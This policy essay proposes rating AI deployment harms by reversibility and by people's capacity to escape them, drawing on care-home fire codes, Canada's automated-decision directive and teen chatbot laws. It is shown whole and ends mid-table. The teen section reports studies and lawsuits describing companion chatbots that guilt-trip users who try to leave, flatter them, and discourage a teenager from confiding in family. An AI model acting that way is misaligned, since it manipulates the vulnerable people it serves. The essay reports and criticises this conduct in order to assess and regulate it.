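Nelson and colleagues also examined eight well-known fires in care homes, each of which had killed at least five people. None of the buildings would have met the draft rules. This is some evidence that the rules were not too lenient, but it can't show how a building that met them would have performed. The researchers had only experts' estimates of that. Experts who had investigated the fires were at least 80% confident that nobody would have died in six of the eight if the buildings had met the ordinary code for lodging houses or hotels, assuming that residents could leave promptly.

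The test showed that raters had classed many residents as needing full help or as very slow, even though they could walk out fast enough to survive a typical fire. The original criterion was whether someone could travel 150 feet in 90 seconds. The revised scoring gave residents 150 seconds to get ready and reach the exit, and added the 3-point category for people who were slow but could manage alone.

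### How agencies used the score

The NFPA put a modified version of the rules into the 1985 edition of the Life Safety Code. A few years later, three members of the original team, Levin, Groner and Paulsen, studied what had happened to the rules. In *Affordable Fire Safety in Board and Care Homes* (1992), they acknowledge that they had favourable opinions of the rules from the start. Of 31 state officials who gave an opinion, most of them from social service agencies, 29 were positive. State fire marshals were less enthusiastic. In preliminary results, about half were positive and the rest were evenly split between neutral and negative.

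Some of the satisfied agencies, however, had avoided relying fully on the scores. Alabama treated every home for elderly people as impractical to evacuate. Tennessee applied the health care requirements if any resident needed physical help to get out, which brought back the problem the researchers had set out to solve. Maryland classed every home as slow until evidence showed otherwise. An Idaho official said the state built all its federally supported homes for people with developmental disabilities to the strictest level. The official explained that the state didn't trust the scores, that residents' abilities changed, and that the state didn't want to move people out to keep a home's rating.

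Officials could also classify a home by timing fire drills. One state fire marshal's office preferred drills because E-scores depended on the judgement of an inspector or house manager, and because homes sometimes falsified their drill records. It still used the scores, but checked them with unannounced drills between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An official in one fire marshal's office complained that owners moved residents out just before announced inspections, which could make drills misleading too.

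The code was also hard to master. The 1991 edition had 296 large pages of small print and referred readers to many other standards. Owners complained that new inspectors demanded changes to homes that earlier inspectors had passed. One owner reported spending $17,000 on improvements before learning that the code did not require them.

Levin and colleagues estimated that a minimal sprinkler system in a former family house would cost $5,000 to $15,000. One owner in San Antonio received bids of $5,416 and $14,620 for the same job. This was a lot of money for homes whose residents lived on federal support of $422 a month in 1992, although some states added to it. Homes with three or fewer residents were exempt from the care-home chapters, so owners had a reason to house fewer people. Other homes might close, leaving their residents in unregulated homes or with nowhere to live. The 1991 edition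 required sprinklers in all new care homes, whatever their residents' abilities, which reduced the choice that the score was designed to give owners.

Known deaths in care-home fires fell from 158 in 1978–81 to 39 in 1982–85 and 29 in 1986–89, then rose to 45 in only two years, 1990 and 1991. Levin and colleagues do not credit the code with the fall, most of which came before the 1985 edition could have had much effect. Some states, including New Jersey, had already tightened their own rules, and the numbers were small enough that chance and better reporting could have affected them. Levin, Groner and Paulsen's final report (1993), also titled *Affordable Fire Safety in Board and Care Homes*, nevertheless concludes that many agencies using the rules found that they provided a high level of safety without excessive cost. All of these agencies had found a workable way to rate evacuation difficulty,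 and many considered it satisfactory.

### Lessons for rating other harms

The case for measuring people's ability to escape is strongest where labels predict it poorly. In the field test, residents who shared a label such as "elderly" differed so much that the label was a poor guide to how hard a home would be to evacuate. The researchers had also removed a separate factor for sensory impairment, so blind residents were scored on how they did in drills and lost no points for blindness itself. Anyone rating exit capacity for an AI deployment will be tempted to rely on age or diagnosis, since both are easy to look up.

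The rating should count only helpers who would be present and able to help. One home in the field test had a low daytime score because it counted 16 staff for 73 elderly residents. Two-thirds of those staff worked in the kitchen or in housekeeping and did little to speed up the evacuation. At night there were only two staff. Similarly, a telephone line for appeals should count as help only during the hours when someone answers it.

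A fast drill under easy conditions is weak evidence that a home could evacuate quickly in an emergency. Another home emptied in 30 seconds during a daytime drill, but its residents included people who had refused to cooperate in earlier drills, were heavily sedated every day or had a history of assaulting others. Nelson and colleagues thought a real evacuation could take considerably longer.

Residents also need to have practised the escape. In a fire at a boarding home in Keansburg, New Jersey, flames blocked the main stairs. Residents of the second-floor women's wing had never used the back exit in a drill. No resident used it during the fire, and several from that wing failed to get out and died. The draft rules gave a home no credit for an exit that its residents had not used in a drill.

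## Rating whether a harm can be undone

The care-home score rated only escape. Operators can repair some of the damage that AI deployments do, sometimes in an afternoon, so a recovery-based tier also needs a rating for reversibility. Canada's federal government has used reversibility to classify its automated systems since 2019, and its experience shows how the rating works and how easily other factors can outweigh it.

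### Six questions about one harm

A reversibility rating starts with one harm to one person. A phrase like "grading errors" is too broad to rate, since some errors cost a student nothing and others cost a degree. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, mention a university that uses AI to grade essays and place students in courses. Suppose such a system wrongly puts a capable first-year student in a remedial writing course that doesn't count towards her degree. The rater has six questions to answer:

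1. What is the harm? She spends a term in the wrong course and cannot start the courses that depend on the right one.
2. Who bears it? She does, along with anyone who helps pay her fees. The university, which chose the system, loses very little.
3. What would restoration require? A lecturer has to reread the essay, and the registrar has to find her a place in the right class.
4. How long would that take? It might take a week if she complains at once.
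5. Who pays? The university pays for the rereading, but she pays for any extra term.
6. What remains afterwards? After a quick correction, she has missed a few classes. After a slow one, she graduates late and loses the income she would have earned in the meantime.

The same error can be undone in September but not in December, when she has already lost the term. The fourth answer is therefore of little use without a deadline. If the right class closes to new students after two weeks, a correction that takes three weeks is too late.

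The rating should come from the answers to the six questions rather than from the type of harm, though categories are a useful checklist of harms to look for. Khan and Prithula sort 66 types of harm into 11 categories and rank the categories by how irreversible they are. They put environmental harm first and financial or occupational harm last, because restitution, insurance or a new job can often make up for lost money. The ranking reflects their judgement, not measured recoveries, and parts of it are odd. Damage to infrastructure ranks as less reversible than injury or illness, although one reason they give is that people may die when a dam or bridge fails. The student's harm is largely financial, so it would get the mildest rank even in December. *HALF* has the same problem with uses of AI. It puts translation in its middle band of harm, but a footnote says that medical translation would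 belong in the severe band.

When Canadian departments rate reversibility, they choose among reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse and irreversible. One way to define these labels using the six questions is as follows.

| Rating | What restoration takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The operator can restore the person fully, at its own cost, before other losses follow | Brief inconvenience |
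| Likely reversible | The operator can usually restore the person, but only after weeks or after a complaint | Small losses that money covers |
| Difficult to reverse | Restoration needs an outsider's agreement, or money and effort the person may not have | Losses that money covers only partly |
| Irreversible | Nobody can restore the main thing the person lost | The harm itself |

One deployment will usually need several ratings, because it can harm different people in different ways. A student with a full scholarship may be able to manage an extra term that would force another student to drop out. The overall rating should be based on the worst realistic case, because an average could look mild if most errors were trivial, even if one ended somebody's education.

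A mild rating does not make a harm permissible. Khan and Prithula compare 11 ethical theories and find that they disagree about how much reversibility matters. It matters a great deal to utilitarians, because a lasting harm does more damage, but it is a minor factor on a rights-based view, because a violation is wrong even if someone later remedies it. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race has wronged them even if it hires them all a week later. The rating helps decide how much protection people need against lasting damage, but other rules have to determine what a company may do to them.

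### Canada's four levels

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. The table lists the levels and some of the requirements for each under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023.

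| Level | Typical impacts | Outside review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's deputy head |
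| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on the review at Levels II to IV, where possible. These people are the most likely to know the lasting effects of a wrong decision.

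The government has since revised the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes keeping each level's wording about reversibility while also taking account of the system's context and data. The changes would require an assistant deputy minister's approval even at Level I, and departments would have to make their routes of appeal "timely, effective, and easy to access". Under the current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), the type of expert review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the level.

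The measures that become stricter at higher levels mostly apply before a decision takes effect. The duty to tell people how to challenge a decision applies at every level. This division is sensible because an appeal can do little about an irreversible harm.

The scoring is less convincing. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* stated that reversibility and expected duration distinguished the levels. In the 2026 version, they are two considerations among many. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. At most 52 of these come from the impact section, where departments rate reversibility and duration, and up to 55 come from the data section.

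Level II covers scores from 26% to 50% of the maximum. If a department describes a system's impacts as irreversible, perpetual and very high, and the system gets the full 52 points for impact, those points alone give it a score of 31%. That would place it in Level II, whose decisions are supposed to be "likely reversible". The system would probably pick up points elsewhere, but it would need about 35 more to reach Level III.

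Precautions can then lower the score by 15% if a department earns at least 80% of the available points for consultation and mitigation. A system with 98 risk points, or 58%, starts in Level III. The reduction lowers it to about 83 points, or 49%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, a human then no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the precautions, such as a good appeals process, may make harm easier to reverse, but others, such as consulting the department's communications staff, do not. The care-home researchers had seen this problem with adding up points, so they required a building to pass separately on fire control, escape and refuge.

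The instruction for missing information is harder to defend. If the answer to a question is unknown, the department must choose the lowest-scoring option, which for reversibility is presumably "reversible". A department that has never checked what happens to people after a wrong decision will therefore get a better rating than one that checked and found lasting damage. The care-home raters followed the opposite rule and scored each resident on a typical bad day. An unknown should count as at least "difficult to reverse" until someone has worked out what restoration would involve.

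### Whether departments complete the assessment

Departments must publish their completed assessments. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* found only 18 entries in the public register in 2024. A government spokesperson said that the requirement covers uses with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, and that many federal uses of AI have no such impact. Borthwick (2021) reported in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that the defence department had done no assessment for two AI hiring services.

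A much larger register followed in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% were for internal use. An internal system can still affect the public, so this figure supports the government's explanation less than it appears to. For example, when an immigration officer uses software to sort applications, the user is a civil servant, but the software affects the applicant. The directive covers such systems because it applies to tools that assist a decision as well as those that make it.

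The gap between 18 and 409 therefore does not measure non-compliance. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also lists exemptions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, and systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified. An auditor would have to decide whether the directive covers each system in the register, then look for a published assessment. Coverage is difficult to determine from the register. Das and colleagues found that it describes the technology but leaves out much of how staff use discretion, and they conclude that it offers "visibility without contestability".

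### European and United Nations criteria

The EU's AI Act uses reversibility less directly. Article 7 covers how the European Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems. The criteria include whether people can reverse the outcome, whether they can opt out of it and whether they are in a vulnerable position. These are close to the two halves of a recovery-based tier, but the Commission applies them to a whole type of use, and companies don't use them to rate their own deployments. If the Commission adds a use, every system of that type must meet the high-risk requirements, which start to apply in late 2027.

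The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights include reversibility among the criteria for which harms a company should address first. A company judges the severity of a harm by its scale, the number of people affected and its "irremediable character". If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and those that delay would make permanent. A smaller problem can therefore take priority over a larger one. For example, a wrongly rejected asylum seeker who is due to be deported on Friday needs attention before a thousand people waiting for refunds.

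HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also considers reversibility, along with scale, scope and probability. The result guides an organisation's choice of safeguards. Of these schemes, only Canada's turns answers about an individual system into a fixed level with fixed duties, so it is the most similar to a recovery-based tier.

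### Why permanence deserves extra weight

A permanent harm usually lasts longer than a reversible one, which is one reason to count it as worse. Economists gave another reason in two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on developing natural land and one by Claude Henry on irreversible investments. They showed that people who simply average over the possible outcomes will take irreversible steps too readily, because the average leaves out the value of being able to decide later, when they know more.

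Suppose a deployment would bring a benefit of 4 now. After that, there is a 70% chance that it turns out to be safe and brings a further benefit of 10, and a 30% chance that it turns out to be harmful and causes a loss of 20. The operator can deploy now, or wait until it knows which is true and give up the first benefit of 4.

- If the operator can withdraw the system in time to avoid the loss, deploying now is worth 4 + (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 11.
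- If it cannot, deploying now is worth 4 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 5.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the operator goes ahead only if the system is safe.

The operator should deploy now in the first case and wait in the second. The two deployments might use the same model and have the same chance of going wrong, and differ only in whether anyone can stop the harm.

In the second case, waiting is better than deploying now because it avoids an expected loss of 6 and gives up only 4. An operator who compared deploying only with never deploying would miss this and go ahead, because deploying is worth 5 and never deploying is worth nothing. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 20%. This holds even if the operator isn't especially afraid of risk, since gains and losses of the same size count equally.

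The argument for waiting depends on the operator learning something during the wait. If only real use can reveal the harm, the operator will know no more a year later. Deploying then would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, compared with 5 for deploying at once. A trial can often solve this problem. Suppose deploying to a tenth of the people first is enough to reveal whether the system is safe. The tenth contribute 0.4 at first and an expected 0.1 later, and the rest contribute 6.3, because they get the system only if it is safe. The total is 6.8, nearly as much as waiting is worth when the operator can learn whether the system is safe without deploying it. But the people in the trial still bear any permanent harm, so it matters who they are and whether they agreed to take part.

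This also means that no fixed multiplier for irreversible harm can be right in every case. *HALF* gives its severe, moderate and mild bands weights of 3, 2 and 1, and acknowledges that its bands involve subjective judgement. Fixed weights are easy to apply, but the extra weight that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument gives to irreversible harm depends on how much people can still learn. That weight is large for a new kind of system that nobody understands yet, but almost nothing for an old one with a well-known error rate, where the harm counts only for its size and duration.

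### When waiting also does permanent harm

Waiting is often unsafe, contrary to the assumption in the example. A hospital that delays a tool for spotting sepsis may lose patients whom the tool would have saved. Deploying it next year can't undo those deaths, so both choices are irreversible in that case.

The same arithmetic can include permanent losses caused by waiting. A loss of 3 would reduce the value of waiting from 7 to 4, so deploying now, at 5, would be the better choice even though the operator cannot withdraw the system. At a loss of 2, the two choices are equal. A rater who considers only the harms of deployment will recommend delay too often.

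In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the questionnaire requires departments to state what would happen if they did not deploy the system. The options range from being unable to deliver the service to missing its performance targets. Departments must also rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. If a department uses the system for only some of its clients, it must consider whether being left out could harm the others.

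Operators have an interest in exaggerating the harm of delay. The fair remedy is to ask both sides the same six questions. A company that says waiting would do permanent harm should name the harm, say who would suffer it, and explain why an existing service or a human worker could not prevent it in the meantime. The hospital might well be able to do this, but a company that wants to launch before its competitor usually could not, because waiting would mostly reduce its own revenue.

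### When a reversed decision leaves the harm in place

In the mid-2010s, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and many of its accusations were false. The agency demanded repayment and penalties, and it took money from people's wages and tax refunds. It later reversed many of the findings. Legally, a reversed finding means the person did not commit fraud and does not owe the debt.

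Much of the harm to the person may remain after a decision is reversed. Suppose the agency takes a claimant's tax refund in March, when she needs it for the deposit on a flat, and returns it two years later. She has still lost the flat, and she may have missed jobs because an employer learned of the accusation. By the definitions in the table above, the decision was likely reversible, but the harm was difficult to reverse.

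Officials can easily confuse reversing a decision with undoing its impacts. Canada's current guidance describes the relevant factor as the "reversibility and duration of the decision", while the 2025 text of the questionnaire covers the impacts that result from the decision. This difference could change the answer. Officials can overturn almost any administrative decision, so a department that rates the decision will nearly always find it reversible. To rate the impacts, it has to find out what people do when their payments stop.

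The rater should therefore follow the harm at least one step beyond the operator's own records, to the first outsider who would react to the decision. That might be a landlord for a benefit decision, an employer for a fraud finding, or, for a refused visa, a university that gives the place to someone else. If the outsider is likely to act before the operator corrects the mistake, the rating should also cover what the outsider does. Any compensation belongs under the last of the six questions.

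### Small harms and late discoveries

Some harms look mild because the rater considers them one at a time. Khan and Prithula describe harms that are minor for each individual but severe across a population, and others that compound. They call these features meta-harms because they concern how harm spreads rather than what it damages.

A harm's reversibility rating should depend on how many of the affected people would actually recover. Suppose a billing system overcharges 200,000 customers by $6 each, and getting a refund takes 40 minutes on the phone. Each overcharge is reversible in principle, but almost nobody will spend 40 minutes to recover $6, so the company keeps most of the $1.2 million. If the company has to refund everyone automatically, the same harm becomes reversible in practice.

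Small harms can also add up for one person. *HALF* puts education, translation and recommendation systems in its middle band partly because bias in them creates cumulative disadvantage. Hiring is a clear example of the problem, although *HALF* places it in the severe band. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but if 30 employers use the same screening tool, the same flaw may get her rejected 30 times and leave her out of work for a year. Each employer could honestly rate its own deployment as likely reversible, since there are other jobs. An accurate rating requires counting all the employers that use the tool, and the company that sells it is in the best position to do that.

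The time needed to reverse a harm includes the time it takes to notice it. Suppose a grading system marks down students who write in a second language. Each student sees only a disappointing grade, and a researcher might not find the pattern until four years later. If the university can then correct the transcripts in a week, the relevant time is four years and a week. By then some of the students will have left, and others will have chosen easier subjects because they believed the grades.

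Records matter more when harms take longer to discover, because a university that deletes essays after one year cannot regrade them after four. The Canadian proposals of 2024 would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides of the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. That would speed up the discovery of harms that people notice and complain about. It would help the students less, because they have no reason to complain and the university could find that pattern only by comparing grades across groups. An operator that cannot explain how anyone would discover a harm should not get a rating better than "difficult to reverse".

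Late discovery also weakens the argument for deploying a system because the operator can always switch it off. In the earlier example, the option to withdraw raised the value of deploying from 5 to 11, but only because the operator found the harm before it was complete. If the chance of finding it in time is *q*, and a late discovery prevents none of the loss, deploying is worth 5 + 6*q*. Waiting is worth 7, so deploying now is better only if *q* is above one in three. An operator with a perfect off switch but only a one-in-five chance of noticing the harm in time should still wait, if it can learn something in the meantime.

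## Rating whether children and teenagers can get away from harm

A teenager can close a chatbot in a second, but that ends only one conversation, and the harms that worry parents and regulators usually build up over many. She may come to depend on the chatbot for comfort, or drift away from her friends. In the worst cases, a chatbot makes a suicidal crisis more dangerous. Companion apps, which companies market as friends or partners, are the obvious concern, but teenagers also confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

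### Five things a teenager needs in order to leave

Exit capacity is easier to check in parts.

| Part | What a rater could check | Sign of a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Whether anything alerts the user before the harm is serious | The chatbot poses as human or agrees with everything |
| Wanting to leave | How the chatbot responds to a goodbye | It uses guilt or curiosity to keep the user talking |
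| Being able to leave | Whether sessions end, and how hard it is to delete an account | Conversations have no natural stopping point |
| Having somewhere else to turn | Whether the service directs users to people who can help at that hour | The chatbot encourages users to confide only in it |
| Having an adult who knows | Whether an adult would learn of a crisis in time to act | Nobody else knows that the teenager uses it |

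A rater can test much of the first three by using the chatbot. The last two depend heavily on the teenager's home and school, which the operator can't see, so it is safest to assume the user has little support.

An attentive adult can make up for some of the other parts of the rating by spotting a problem that the child has missed, but this isn't always enough. A California Legislature analysis describes a 17-year-old boy with autism in Texas who became isolated after growing attached to a chatbot. His parents worried about the time he spent with it and tried to limit his use, but the chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to harm himself.

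### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The most detailed evidence on leaving comes from adults and simulated users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the user's side of 200 conversations with each app. In each one, the simulated user said it was leaving after four exchanges.

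In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others claimed that the chatbot would suffer. The rate ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and gave no manipulative replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

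The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

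A separate survey found that people rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app. An operator that relied on complaints or cancellations could therefore miss the tactic that kept people on the app longest.

An extra minute and a half is not a serious harm, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone struggled to give up an app for good. It also can't show how a 14-year-old would react. The audit is more directly useful, because a rater could repeat it on any companion app without involving a child. But it tests only the easy case, a user whose conversation with the chatbot has lasted just four messages.

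### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

The largest trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also studied adults. It followed 981 people with an average age of 40 for four weeks. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked them to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

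People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

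Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day overall and under 28 for the heaviest user, so the results are weak evidence about a teenager who talks to an AI companion all evening. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones. A rater therefore shouldn't assume that a general chatbot, such as a homework helper, is safe just because it wasn't designed as a companion.

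There is less research on minors than on adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence uneven and warns that findings about adults do not automatically apply to adolescents. It cites tests in which consumer chatbots responded inconsistently to messages about teenage health crises. Companion products raised particular concern. The review also cites pooled studies suggesting that chatbots can reduce depression and distress in some settings, although the studies were short and their results varied widely.

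*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) gets closer to teenagers' own accounts by analysing Reddit discussions relevant to them, which it groups into 53 topics under seven themes. People described chatbots as a source of support and a place to explore their identity, but also as a cause of dependence and damage to their schoolwork and social lives. The posts show that these problems occur, but not how often, since people who can't stop using a chatbot have more reason to post about it.

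In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected accounts from users aged 18 to 25, some of whom felt that relying on AI had weakened their abilities. Because the users were young adults, the study is at best weak evidence about minors. None of this work measures how long a dependent 14-year-old takes to give up a chatbot, which is what a rater would most want to know.

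### Two deaths and what capability would have predicted

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that the company had released the product without adequate safeguards for children. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the allegations.

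Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their complaint, it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

Many more claims have followed. Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that flattery and imitation of human emotion helped build users' dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco, including one concerning a 15-year-old in Lebanon (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

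If the central allegations in the Garcia and Raine cases are true, rating the models by capability would probably have missed the risk in both. Adam Raine used GPT-4o, the same model as the adults in the OpenAI and MIT trial, whose average score for emotional dependence after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A test of the model's abilities could not have distinguished a 40-year-old who chatted for five minutes a day from a 16-year-old who confided in it at length. In the Garcia case, a capability rating would probably have understated the risk, because Character.AI's models were not among the most capable of their time.

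The goodbye audit fits this pattern. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the gap between Flourish and the other apps to what each company designed its app to do. But they did not compare the underlying models' abilities, so capability could also have had some effect.

A recovery-based rating could have missed the Raine case too. Judged by its intended use, a homework helper has few of the warning signs in the table. The rater would have had to look at how teenagers were actually using it and rate it again when they began to confide in it.

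### Rules that depend on the user's age

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for handling suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AI Law Wiki's *California SB 1119 AB 2023 Child Safety Chatbot 2026* also lists reminders to take a break, disclosures every three hours and a ban on sexually explicit content for minors. Three hours is a long interval, since even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 30 minutes a day.

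In September 2026 California went further with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). OpenAI supported the law.

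New York's governor signed a law in October that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists 12 kinds of feature that chatbots may not use with people under 18. Many of them correspond to parts of exit capacity:

- A chatbot that claims to be human or to have emotions makes the harm harder to notice.
- Flattery and emotional appeals make a user less willing to leave.
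- Encouraging secrecy, or discouraging a child from seeking help, cuts off the people who could step in.

The New York law also bars a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session, presumably because a chatbot that remembers feels more like a friend. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't cover users outside the state, so it wouldn't have protected the boy in Lebanon.

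Congress has not agreed on a national rule. The House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but it left out a duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced its own proposals, which also cover chatbots. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). China's time limits and age checks for companion apps also depend on whether the user is a minor.

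Some companies have set their own age rules. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their accounts and behaviour in January 2026, and it restricts what ChatGPT will do for users it believes are minors.

### Age is a crude stand-in

All of these rules base protection on age, but being under 18 is probably as poor a guide to who can escape as being elderly was in the care homes. A 17-year-old with close friends and an observant parent may find it easier to leave a chatbot than a lonely 19-year-old who has just moved to a new city.

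The case for using age is that a company can apply it to millions of people. It can't interview each user about their friends and family, and most people would object if it tried. Age itself also matters, because minors have less experience to judge a relationship by and less freedom to find help for themselves. The sensible compromise is to give the protections to every minor, and to adults where they would be only a small burden.

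Adam's Law allows something close to this, because an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's law has a similar effect, because an operator can use the banned features only with people it has verified are adults. A company that drops manipulative goodbyes for everyone does not need to know which users are minors.

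Companies that check ages will make mistakes, so stricter limits on minors require more accurate checks. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one million of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check misses 100,000 minors and flags 450,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. If the minors' version only leaves out flattery and emotional appeals, most of those adults lose little. If minors can't use the service at all, those adults have to prove their age or go without it.

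Proving one's age can mean giving a company an identity document or a face scan, which is a particular worry for someone who uses a chatbot to discuss their health or sexuality. Under New York's law, operators can't accept a user's own word that they are an adult. They must offer more than one way to prove it, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These protections reduce the loss of privacy, but people must still rely on companies to delete what they collect.

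### When protection takes something away

Excluding minors can also remove something that helps them. Ambrose, writing for a technology policy institute, opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The objection is strongest for teenagers who have nobody else to talk to, who also have the lowest exit capacity. A time limit may cut off a teenager while she is describing suicidal thoughts. An alert to her parents could save her life, but it could put her in danger if she is afraid of them.

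The best response is to restrict features before restricting access. A chatbot can answer a user's questions about depression without claiming to be in love with them, and it can refer them to a crisis line instead of ending the session. When a parent may be part of the problem, the operator needs another adult to contact, such as a counsellor. A total ban is harder to justify unless the harmful features are the product, as they arguably are in an app that sells simulated romance to children.

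Restrictions on features also have drawbacks. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would have covered tutoring and accessibility tools. The final text exempts some research and technical tools that can't respond on other topics. But a reading tutor that falls outside the exemption could break the law by remembering that a pupil has dyslexia. That rule makes sense for a companion but very little for a tutor, which is a reason to write such rules for each deployment.

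Taking away an AI companion can also do harm. In 2023 Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic roleplay feature, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched a successor, but users protested and it restored the model for paying users within days. Some people said they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. These accounts come from people upset enough to speak up, and mostly from adults, so they can't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted.

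Young users' attachment to chatbots is still a reason to avoid sudden bans. An operator can give notice, reduce use gradually and offer human support to people who are struggling. Character.AI did some of this by capping minors' open-ended chats at two hours a day and lowering the cap before it ended those chats altogether. New users have no attachment to break, so a regulator could apply a ban to them at once and phase it in for everyone else.

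Grief at losing a chatbot is also evidence about exit capacity. A user who could have left easily in the first week may find it painful after a year, even if the steps for leaving are the same. A rating from launch day will therefore overstate how easily long-term users can leave, and the operator should rate the service again as users become attached. If switching the service off would make users suffer, the operator also can't count shutdown as a quick and harmless remedy.

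## Rating whether patients can get away from harm

An adult with sound judgement and a supportive family may still be unable to escape a medical error. She may not know enough to recognise the mistake, or someone else may control the treatment she needs. Her exit capacity depends heavily on who is using the AI system and at what point in her care.

### Three patients

A 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing at night. He has used his inhaler four times without relief, and he asks a chatbot whether he should go to hospital. A second patient is seeing a doctor, who uses an AI tool to help choose her treatment. A third, an older woman, is about to leave hospital. Her insurer uses an algorithm to help decide whether to pay for a stay in a nursing facility, and the insurer refuses.

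| Patient | Who could notice an error | How soon | What alternative exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man asking a chatbot | Only he or someone with him | Perhaps not until he gets worse | An emergency department, if he realises he needs one |
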